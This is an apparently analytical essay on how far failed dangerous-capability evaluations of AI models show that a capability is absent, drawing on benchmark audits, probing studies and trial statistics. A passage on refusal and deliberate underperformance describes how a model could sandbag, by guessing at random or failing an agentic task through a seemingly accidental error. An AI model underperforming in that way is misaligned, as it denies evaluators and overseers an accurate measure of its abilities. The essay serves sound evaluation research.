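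In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer rejects what he calls the Probabilistic View, on which missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when scientists would have strongly expected to find it. He points out that scientists who study the distant past seldom expect to find any particular trace, yet they still argue from absence. He suggests that they are right to do so because it gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. This is compatible with the averaging rule, which allows a low score to count for very little when success was unlikely. It also suggests that a weak result can help testers work out which assumption about the setup to check next.

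### Limited margins and unlimited ones

The averaging rule shows that a low score should lower an estimate, but an evaluator could still avoid this by widening the margin after every result. Fixing the margin beforehand prevents this, because later results can then count against it. For example, she might write down, before any further work, that a model scoring 10% on a test would not exceed 30% with ten times the elicitation effort. If another team puts in that effort and reaches 45%, her margin was too narrow. If several teams reach only 12%, she has a good reason to use a narrower margin next time.

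Some models can also pass with a very wide margin. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, says that GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. GPT-2 presumably falls far short of any dangerous threshold, even with a generous allowance for better scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out tasks). The paper concludes that developers who argue from inability need to show a large margin of safety, because better scaffolding could make AI systems dangerous after release. It rates such arguments as potentially strong but expects them to scale poorly, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. If one day no leading model can pass with a sensible margin, the reason could be that the models have become dangerous, not that the margin is unfalsifiable.

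*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, describes this kind of limited margin. It advises companies to translate each dangerous threshold into a test score and add a safety buffer in case their tests don't bring out the model's full ability. A company that can't translate the threshold can still name a lower score that would trigger a reassessment.

Companies that claim their models are safe can be just as hard to refute. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for concluding that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities partly because they did not do well enough on professional-level Capture the Flag challenges (hacking puzzles). Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have indicated danger. Like the evaluator with the unlimited margin, a company that never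 names that score can treat any result as support for its conclusion.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* replaces the claim that a model can't do something with the claim that it succeeds less often than a stated rate, which can be checked with a one-sided hypothesis test. A model with a true success rate of 10% or more would fail 29 independent attempts in a row at most 4.7% of the time, so an evaluator who sees 29 such failures can reject a rate of 10% or more at the usual 5% level. But that conclusion covers only the setup the evaluator tested, and the unlimited margin concerns setups that nobody has tried.

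Barnett and Thiergart admit that the size of an allowance is uncertain, but that does not make it infinite. An evaluator who is unsure whether the true allowance is a factor of two or ten can still rule out a factor of a million.

### Taking precautions without believing the model is dangerous

The decision to take precautions depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on what evaluators believe about the model. Cautious evaluators may therefore recommend strict safeguards even when a low score has changed their beliefs. The objection is appealing partly because this can look as if the score made no difference to what they believe.

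Suppose that precautions cost 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous, and that they would prevent a harm of H units if it is. They are worth taking when the probability of danger multiplied by H is more than 1, or in other words when the probability is above 1/H. (Kaur's rule in the earlier example used odds of 1 to 100, or 0.99%, because Kaur counts the cost of delay only when the model turns out to be safe.)

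The table uses the two earlier low-score estimates, 2.1% and 17.6%. People who favour wide margins might expect a miss rate of about 5% from a good knowledge test and about 50% from an agentic one.

| Harm, if precautions cost 1 | Precautions worthwhile above | After a low score, if the test misses 5% (estimate 2.1%) | If it misses 50% (estimate 17.6%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25% | No | No |
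| 10 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 1% | Yes | Yes |

With a harm of 100, an evaluator should recommend precautions after a low score on either test, even though she thinks the model is very probably harmless. With a harm of 10, she should recommend them only after a low score on the agentic test. If precautions prevented only half of the harm, all the thresholds would double. The threshold for a harm of 100 would then be 2%, just below the 2.1% estimate.

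So an evaluator who recommends strict safeguards after a low score hasn't necessarily ignored the score. But the objection is partly right in practice. At the prior of 30%, precautions are already worthwhile for any harm above 3.3. After a low score on the test that misses half of capable models, they are still worthwhile for any harm above 5.7. For those harms, she will recommend the same precautions whether the model passes or fails, and a developer can reasonably complain that the test can't change her recommendation. A low score on the test that misses 5% can change it for harms up to about 48.

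This is less discouraging if evaluators can choose among precautions with different costs. Against a harm of 100, a precaution that costs 20 is worth taking at a probability of 30% but not at 17.6%, while one that costs 5 is worth taking at both. A low agentic score could then let a developer skip the most expensive safeguards but keep the cheaper ones. If the only safeguard is cheap and the harm is very large, however, a weak test has to be justified by something other than that decision, such as what evaluators learn from the failures.

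### Easy tests and hard tests

The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) starts from almost the opposite worry. It follows the chief executive of an AI company who wants to know whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The model does well on biology exams, but critics reply that anyone could have looked up the answers. Experts then write questions that a search engine can't answer, and models do as well as biology PhD students given an hour per question and full internet access. Critics reply that making a virus takes more than facts. The next test involves working out why laboratory procedures have gone wrong. Models at the time performed well below PhD researchers on it, so the executive can release the model with some relief.

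The essay's main point is that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, because the tests are so much easier than making a weapon. Every pass leads to a harder test, and the author fears that models could pass all of them while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. This is the reverse of the evaluator who always finds an excuse for a low score, since here people explain away high scores. The essay proposes agreeing in advance on a test that would settle the matter. In one version, non-experts would have three months and $50,000 each to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet.

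Barnett and Thiergart treat success as conclusive and failure as uninformative. This doesn't contradict the essay, because their claim is about the task in the test and the essay's is about a much harder task outside it. A model that could guide a beginner through making a virus should find it fairly easy to diagnose a failed experiment, so a model that can't diagnose one probably can't guide the beginner either.

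Here are two invented tests that show the trade-off, again starting from a 30% probability that the model is dangerous:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models that pass | 98% | 50% |
| Harmless models that pass | 60% | 0% |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 41.2% | 100% |
| Probability of danger after a failure | 2.1% | 17.6% |

Making a test harder makes a high score stronger evidence that a model has a capability, but makes a low score weaker evidence that it lacks one. Developers who want strong evidence in both cases therefore need both easy and hard tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models how well testing tracks the most dangerous things that AI systems can do, makes a related recommendation about building tests over time, which is to balance investment between tests of more severe abilities and tests close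 to the current estimated frontier.

The essay's inference from failure to safety also depends on good elicitation. According to one of its footnotes, the human experts in the laboratory-procedure study could use tools and the models could not, and models with web search or further training might do much better. A dangerous model might therefore fail the easy test because it lacked a search engine that any terrorist would have. The low miss rate in the table depends on this not happening.

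Suppose instead that a fault in the setup, such as a missing tool or a bug, makes 30% of all models fail the easy test whatever their ability. Dangerous models would then fail it 31.4% of the time instead of 2%, and harmless ones 58% instead of 40%. The probability of danger after a failure would be 18.8%, slightly higher than after a failure on the hard test. Failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the evaluator has good reason to think that a capable model would have passed it in the same setup.

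## The case that test format is the wrong dividing line

If a faulty setup can make a capable model fail an easy test, an unchecked quiz may be worse evidence that a model lacks a capability than an agentic test run by people who read the logs and confirmed that a capable model could have passed. People who reject the division by format can point to question tests on which models scored near zero even though they could answer most of the questions, and to experiments in which models seemed to hold facts that they didn't state when asked.

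### Question tests that failed capable models

Berriche and colleagues, whose audit uncovered the five-token limit on SecEval, ran ten models on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They treated a score as the result of five stages: the questions, the prompt, the settings for generating a reply, the rules for reading and marking it, and the averaging. Where they could, they changed one setting and kept the rest fixed. They found 15 kinds of fault, and every benchmark had at least two of them.

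On SecEval, the token limit made all 2,189 of GPT-5.4's requests fail, so a model that could score 81.4% scored 0.3%. The official settings for RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 questions, stop the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its first line break came partway through the reasoning, so it never reached an answer and scored 0.0%. When the auditors let it finish and removed the reasoning before marking, it scored 85.9%.

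The prompt for CyberMetric showed the answer format as "ANSWER: X", and four of the ten models mishandled the placeholder. One copied it out, one continued writing the instructions, and two returned mostly empty replies. Foundation-Sec, a model specialised for security work, scored 1.0%, against a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. Marking rules could lower scores as much as prompts could. The same replies from Primus-Merged, another security model, scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when the whole reply had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to.

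Those are the worst cases. Some of the choices that ruined one model's score changed most models' scores by only a few points:

| Choice in the test | Models affected | Largest change, in points | Median change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for finding the answer in a reply | 8 of 10 | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Ranking the options by probability, or marking a written answer | 8 of 10 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
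| Asking directly, with examples, or for step-by-step reasoning | 10 of 10 | 40 | 7 |
| Strict or lenient credit for naming the attacker behind an incident | 10 of 10 | 70 | 33.5 |
| Placeholder in the CyberMetric prompt (estimated from unaffected models) | 4 of 10 | 90.9 | 81.3 |

The medians cover only the affected models. The token limit and the line break each affected a single model, so they have no median. A change of one or three points won't alter a safety decision unless the score is close to a threshold. But an evaluator with one model and one score can't tell from the median whether hers is the exception.

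The audit also offers evidence that low scores can be less reliable than high ones. Berriche and colleagues reran every model through a single harness with consistent settings and used a language model to mark the answers. The highest score on each benchmark moved by less than five points. The lowest rose on all eight, by 10 points on CTI-Bench and by 84 on CyberMetric, where it went from 1.0% to 85.2%. Some of the rise came from the marker accepting right answers in unexpected formats. That seems fair, because the auditors found that none of the benchmarks set out to test whether a model follows a format.

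Faults in a test can also raise a score. On a CTI-Bench task about the root causes of software flaws, the marking program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, and because the program ignored unreadable replies, the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong would have given 0.2%. With the consistent settings, the model scored 70.9%.

These findings show that question tests can mislead as badly as agentic ones, but not that they do so as often. The auditors did not examine any long agentic tasks or check whether the faults occur outside cybersecurity.

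### Facts that a model holds but does not state

Even a faultless question test could mislead if a model had learned a fact but failed to produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They used about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for, and who wrote a book. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model mark them. If the standard correct answer was missing, they added it to the list.

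They then compared ways of ranking the answers on each list. External methods used only the probabilities the model gives to its output, including the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether an answer was right. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. The probe was trained on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one ranked higher.

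One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's list had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three pairs when answers were scored by the probability of generating them, in five when they were scored by the probability of "True", and in all eight when they were scored by the probe. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

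The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, 70% of pairs against 50%), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required that no rewording of the answer had appeared and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%.

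All 1,000 answers were wrong on 56% of questions, and the 7.2% is about one in eight of those. So a model that failed 1,000 times usually did lack the fact, at least as far as this probe could detect. A better probe might find more cases where the model knew it.

An earlier study, *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), claimed a larger gap on weaker evidence. It reported that Llama-3-8B's most probable next token was correct on 17.2% of questions from the database DBpedia, while at least one of its five most probable tokens was correct on 57.9%. The study counted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer as correct, so "Mark" would count as a match for "Martin".

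### Challenges to the hidden-knowledge experiments

Other researchers doubt that probes detect knowledge of the truth. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from memory, not whether what it recalls is true. A wrong answer that the model strongly associates with the subject, as it might associate Seattle with the capital of Washington state, can come from nearly the same internal process as a right one. This is a reason to distrust a probe that judges answers one at a time. It is a weaker objection to Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, because their probe still did better than the external methods even though most of the wrong answers on their lists came from the model itself and so were likely to include strong associations like BMW.

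In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states often did about as well, apparently because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where two models differed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Shared difficulty can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, which compared answers to the same question. But the 5% advantage suggests that a model's hidden states may hold only a modest amount of information about its own knowledge that another model's states lack.

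The most direct rebuttal comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%, which looks like a complete lack of ability. Yet when a probe of the model's internal states was given one valid and one invalid conclusion, it scored the valid one higher 96% of the time.

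The model's output probabilities did nearly as well, at 89%. The model was so biased towards YES that evidence for NO shifted the probabilities but never enough to change its answer. Adjusting a single number, the threshold between YES and NO, raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect (81.4%) and needed no access to probabilities. The probe's advantage over the output probabilities also shrank as models got larger, from about 8 points in the 0.6B model to less than 1 point in an 8B one. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

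That conclusion is probably too broad for factual recall. Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which a badly placed threshold can't affect, and the probe still beat the external methods, including the probability of "True". The results may differ because Villuri and colleagues asked models to check logic and positions on a grid, not to remember facts. Ashuach and colleagues found a private advantage on facts but not on mathematics, which fits this explanation. None of these experiments used a model near the frontier.

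In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models using only the models' replies. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage where it originally appeared. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four ordinary questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For instance, a model might be able to say where Oasis played its first concert, but not which band played its first concert at that club.

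GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% even with reasoning. A fact counted as unknown if a model failed any one of the four questions, so the models could often have given a useful answer about such a fact. The recall failures still matter for safety tests. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% of those from obscure ones, and hazardous technical details are presumably closer to the obscure end. In small models, missing facts were a larger problem than recall. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters lacked 85% of the facts.

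Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals. For example, when models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Larger budgets have also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

### Does unstated knowledge count as a capability?

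If a capability is whatever reasonable elicitation can bring out, it clearly includes facts that appear once a model reasons first and the skill that four worked examples brought out in Qwen3-0.6B. The 9% in *Inside-Out* is harder to classify. A user who asks the same question 1,000 times and never sees the right answer gets nothing from the model, even if a classifier would have recognised that answer.

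The practical gains were small too. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among a model's 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% only when they added the correct answer to the list themselves, which a user could do only by already knowing it. So the experiment is weak evidence that these models could have given users more correct answers, but better evidence that they had learned some of the facts they failed to state. This distinction matters most for open-weight models, because users can train them further, and bringing out a stored fact may take less training than teaching a new one.

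Recognising an answer can be enough if something else supplies the candidates. An agent with a search engine may find a dozen conflicting pages, and if it can pick out the correct one, it doesn't need to recall the answer. Knowledge that looks useless in a quiz could therefore matter in an agentic task.

Multiple-choice tests avoid part of this problem because they show the model the right answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled with reverse questions when they had to answer in their own words, but had no more trouble with them than with direct questions when given options. Other things being equal, a low multiple-choice score is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than a low score on open questions.

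### Refusal, deliberate underperformance and suppressed knowledge

A model can also score low because it did not answer questions it could have answered. Tests of dangerous knowledge are especially likely to trigger refusals because their questions resemble requests that developers train models to decline. If the scoring program checks only for an answer letter, it marks a refusal as wrong. Hosting services may also block a question before the model replies. Berriche and colleagues turned off these filters for the two commercial models in their audit so that questions about hacking would not be blocked.

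Letting a model abstain can have a similar effect. Many question tests include an instruction to answer "unsure" when the model doesn't know, to discourage made-up answers. When Tao and colleagues blocked the words for "unsure", Llama-3-70B's score on questions about the best-known DBpedia entries rose from 11.2% to 23.0%.

Sandbagging may leave no visible sign. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of four-option questions and would score about 85% if it guessed the rest. If it chose a wrong option whenever it knew the right one, it would score about 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and an evaluator should notice. If it picked every answer at random, it would score about 25% and look as if it knew none of the answers. If it deliberately missed only some of the questions it could answer, it could pass for a mediocre model. Sandbagging is probably harder to spot in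 an agentic test, where a model could fail a 40-step task by mistyping one command, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

Developers also train models to withhold dangerous knowledge or try to make them forget it. Some of these methods only hide the knowledge, and a little further training can bring it back. A low score might then be a fair measure of a model available only through its developer's service, but a poor one once someone can download and retrain the model.

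All three causes affect both formats, which supports the case against dividing tests by format. The fine-tuning remedy described earlier works better for knowledge tests than for agentic ones, but it is less reliable when a model is deliberately holding back.

### The reply that quiz faults are easy to find

People who trust knowledge tests more can accept everything in the audit and still defend that preference, because faults in a quiz are usually easy to see and fix. All of GPT-5.4's requests on SecEval returned an error message, so an evaluator who opened a single reply would have found the problem. The 0.3% score was also suspiciously low, since choosing one letter at random for each question would have scored about 14% (many of the questions need more than one letter). Raising the token limit from five to 16 fixed the problem.

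Repeating a quiz also takes little time and money. An evaluator who has saved the replies can correct a marking rule and re-mark them without running the model again. Calderon and colleagues estimate that running their full set of questions on a frontier model costs about $500, including eight answers to every question. METR's tests on long tasks, by contrast, take at least a week or two.

This reply works best for the most obvious faults. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on RedSage-Bench when a program searched its written replies for an answer, and 86.6% when the test ranked the options by probability. The lower score doesn't look wrong, because it is well above chance and could easily be a weaker model's true score. Facts that a model has stored but can't recall are no easier to detect, because the model gives an ordinary wrong answer.

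Someone also has to check a quiz for faults, and the audit found faults in published benchmarks that researchers use to compare models. The documentation left 36 of 72 pipeline settings (nine for each of the eight benchmarks) unspecified and contradicted the released code on eight more. A reader who has only the published score can't do the checks that make a quiz trustworthy. Some faults also require a judgement about what the test is for, such as whether a partly correct answer deserves credit.

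An invented example shows how format and checking might combine. Start again from a 30% probability that the model has the capability, and suppose that 40% of setups, in either format, contain a fault that makes every model score low. Without a fault, the knowledge test misses 2% of capable models and the agentic test misses 20%, and models without the capability always score low. Evaluators then check their setups, for example by running a model already known to pass, and repair 95% of the faults in knowledge tests but only half of those in agentic ones. After a low score, the probability that the model has the capability is:

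| | Knowledge test | Agentic test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody checked the setup | 15.0% | 18.2% |
| Evaluators checked and repaired it | 1.7% | 13.4% |

Without checks, the two formats are almost equally weak evidence, and a checked agentic test is slightly better than an unchecked quiz. When both are checked, the quiz is much better. If evaluators could repair 95% of the faults in agentic tests as well, the 13.4% would fall to 8.5%, and almost all of the remaining gap would come from capable models that fail in a sound setup.

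## How many attempts, and how many are independent

A capable model can fail by chance even in a sound setup, and agentic tests usually allow few attempts. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated corporate network, while published quizzes have hundreds or thousands of questions. Paying for more runs would not fully close the gap, because the formats differ in more than sample size.

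### What ten failures rule out

Suppose a model scores 25% on a 500-question test with four options per question, which is the score expected from guessing. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 25% plus or minus 3.8 points. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 25% + 75% × k. At the top of the interval, 28.8%, the model would know only about 5% of the answers.

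Now suppose an agent fails a task in all ten of its runs. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, which makes the bound 25.9%. An attacker who made ten attempts with an agent that had a 25.9% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The equivalent two-sided bound, which is comparable to the quiz interval above, is 30.8%.

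Kaur traces the bound to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA, about studies with no observed events. Their shortcut, the "rule of three", approximates the bound as 3/n when n is large.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63.2% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

The quiz loses its advantage when the numbers are equal, since 500 failed runs would give a tighter bound than 500 questions. A ten-question quiz would be nearly useless, because a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would still get three or fewer right about one time in six. The obstacle to doing 500 runs is compute. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, they could use 50 billion tokens.

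When an agent never succeeds, the usual formula for error bars gives a standard error of zero, however few attempts it made, as if the evaluator knew that it could never succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) warns against reading it that way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues more broadly that error bars based on the central limit theorem work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but are usually far too narrow for small, specialised ones.

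Some tests are too small to support a negative claim even if every run fails. An agent with a true success rate of 10% fails ten runs in a row 34.9% of the time, so a ten-run test can't establish that the rate is below 10%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their one-sided test to published data and concluded that several widely cited negative findings came from evaluations with too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

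They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If an evaluator checks ten capabilities and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the model lacks each one, the risk of at least one mistake could be as high as 40%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a 10% success rate from 29 to 51. An evaluator can reduce the number of runs by weighing the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that this takes up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

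### What one attempt is worth

The strength of the evidence depends on both the number of attempts and how differently a dangerous model and a harmless one would behave on each. Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, works this out for harmful outputs, not for abilities. Suppose a tester sends a model 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench set, and gets no harmful reply. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, the unsafe model would get this result 59.4% of the time and the acceptable one 77.1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so the result would lower a 30% estimate that the model is unsafe only to 24.8%.

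If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would have a ratio of 0.07 and lower the estimate to 3.0%. A tester who wants to cut the odds to a tenth needs 458 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms but hopeless for very rare ones.

Kaur's two models are hard to tell apart because one is only twice as bad as the other. A test of whether an agent can do a task at all may separate the possibilities much better. If a capable agent succeeds in 20% of runs and an incapable one never does, ten failures in ten independent runs are 0.8^10, or 0.107, times as likely from the capable agent as from the incapable one. That is much stronger evidence than 520 clean prompts provide at the lower harm rates.

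By the same arithmetic, a wrong answer on a quiz question is more informative than a failed run on a difficult agentic task. Suppose a model that has the knowledge being tested answers 85% of the questions correctly, while a model without it guesses and gets 25%. One wrong answer then has a ratio of 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.2. One failed run by the agent has a ratio of 0.8, so it takes seven failed runs to reach about 0.2. The quiz therefore has the advantage of both more trials and more informative ones. Easier agentic tasks, on which a capable agent would succeed most of the time, would narrow the gap.

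Tests miss a model that is only just dangerous more often than a very dangerous one, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* gives a way to calculate the difference. It places danger on a single scale and assigns tests a sensitivity at each level. If the sensitivity is a constant r, the probability of missing a model d units above a threshold is e^(−r × d). With an invented r of 2, evaluators would miss 82% of models 0.1 units above the threshold, 14% of those one unit above and 2% of those two units above. In its basic form, the theory has no term for a fault that defeats every test at once, so more testing always brings the calculated miss rate closer to zero.

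### When more runs stop helping

Runs may share a cause of failure. Let s be the probability that the setup blocks a capable model in every run, for example because a tool is broken, and let q be its success rate per run otherwise. Then:

miss rate = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)^n

More runs shrink the last factor, but the miss rate can't fall below s. Take purely illustrative values of 30% for s and 20% for q. The miss rate is 0.375 after ten runs and 0.300 after 100. Starting from a 30% probability that the model has the capability, the standard updating rule gives these estimates when every run fails:

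| Runs, all failed | s = 0 | s = 2% | s = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.6% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 12.8% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 5.1% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 0.90% | 11.4% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.85% | 11.4% |

With s at 30%, the setup accounts for most of the miss rate by the fourth run. Ninety more runs after the tenth lower the estimate by only 2.5 points. If the evaluator halved s to 15% and kept the original ten runs, the estimate would fall to 9.4%. She should look for faults in the setup before running more attempts. If the model has the capability and fails ten straight runs, the probability that the setup is to blame is 80%.

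The same is true of knowledge tests. The usual formula gives GPT-5.4's 0.3% score on SecEval an error bar of about a quarter of a percentage point. That error bar measures only how consistently the five-token limit produced the wrong result.

The formula assumes that a fault blocks the model completely. If the fault only makes success less likely, additional runs still provide evidence. For example, if the faulty setup cut q from 20% to 1%, 100 failures would lower the estimate to 4.5% instead of 11.4%. Evaluators rarely know which kind of fault they have, because 100 failures look the same either way.

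Using different setups can lower the estimate more than repeating one. Suppose the evaluator splits her ten runs evenly between two harnesses, each with a 30% chance of blocking the model. If the faults are independent, the miss rate is (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8^5)^2, or 0.28, and the estimate falls to 10.7%, which is lower than 100 runs in a single harness would achieve. In practice the faults may not be independent, because both harnesses might connect to the same hosting service, or the same team might make the same mistake in both.

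Kaur applies a similar standard to red-teaming. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on earlier replies, has run one trial. A second independent trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the calculation in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

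### Repeated runs of one task

Suppose an agent can always break into one in five networks of a certain type and can never break into the others. An evaluator who picks ten such networks at random and attacks each once will miss the ability 10.7% of the time. If she picks one network and attacks it ten times, she will miss the ability 80% of the time. The second case follows the same formula with s at 80%, except that the shared cause is now the choice of task. This problem seems to occur in practice, since METR found that GPT-5 always failed on some tasks near its time horizon and always succeeded on others.

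Statisticians call such data grouped or hierarchical. Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, give the variance of an average score over M tasks with N runs each:

variance = τ² / M + w / (M × N)

Here τ² is the variance of true success rates between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single run within a task. Extra runs per task shrink only the second term. In a simulation, Milletarì and Kundu drew success rates for 20 tasks at random between 0 and 100% and ran each task 20 times. The average score was 48.3%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. By their formula, running each of the 20 tasks 100 times would still leave an expected standard error of 6.5 points. Running 400 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2.5.

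The larger figure applies if the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. For those 20 tasks alone, the standard error in the simulation was only about 2 points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use models that also estimate each question's difficulty. NIST, the US standards institute that published their report, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark from "generalized accuracy", which covers the wider population of questions the benchmark represents. Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are nearly always about the wider population. Barnett and Thiergart add that real tasks don't come from a standardised set.

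Quiz questions can also come in families on the same topic, and a model that misses one question in a family will often miss the others. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. For 500 questions in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of 147 independent questions and widens the quiz's error bar from 3.8 points to 7. The correction matters more for a model with patchy knowledge than for one that is purely guessing, because pure guesses are unrelated to one another.

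Published reports rarely give enough detail to make the correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful replies to 4 of 328 prompts, but testers collected five replies to each prompt. Readers can calculate a confidence interval for the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply (0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of the 1,640 replies that were harmful. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI developers. Only one result included both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none included information on how strongly the cases depended on one another.

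Ignoring the groups can also distort comparisons between models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four statistical methods on question tests and an agentic benchmark. The methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could make two models look different when they were not. Resampling whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted a lot with the amount of data. A Bayesian model with a separate term for each level of grouping was the most stable on the agentic benchmark.

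Repeated runs of one task still help show whether the agent can do it at all. Milletarì and Kundu compared Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-27b with a further-trained version on 507 business tasks, such as handling bookings and insurance. On single attempts, the trained version scored 3.9 to 14.5 points higher, depending on the type of business. But the two versions' calculated chances of at least one success in 20 attempts were almost equal. The original model could apparently already do most of these tasks some of the time, and training mainly made it more reliable. For dangerous tasks that an attacker can easily retry, the chance of at least one success matters more than the single-attempt score.

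### Averages and guarantees

Even unlimited runs on well-chosen tasks would support only certain kinds of claim. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that a limited number of tests can establish a model's average performance on a known range of tasks, whatever the model's internal workings. If a claim covers many environments, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of environments when they have nothing in common. It grows far more slowly when they overlap heavily, because one test can then provide evidence about several environments.

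A claim about every possible input is much harder to establish. Wu and colleagues imagine a model that either never fails or fails only on one small block of inputs at an unknown place. With about a billion possible inputs and a block of 201, an evaluator who tries 1.3 million inputs has at most a 25% chance of hitting the block. Otherwise she sees no failures and can't tell which kind of model she has.

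Wu and colleagues consider hidden failures in a model that someone wants to certify as reliable, but their argument still works if 1 marks a success instead of a failure. The evaluator then can't rule out a dangerous ability that only a few unusual prompts trigger. Such an ability might matter little in practice, since an attacker searching at random would have the same trouble finding it. It matters more if the attacker has a better way to search, or if the model can produce the right conditions for itself.

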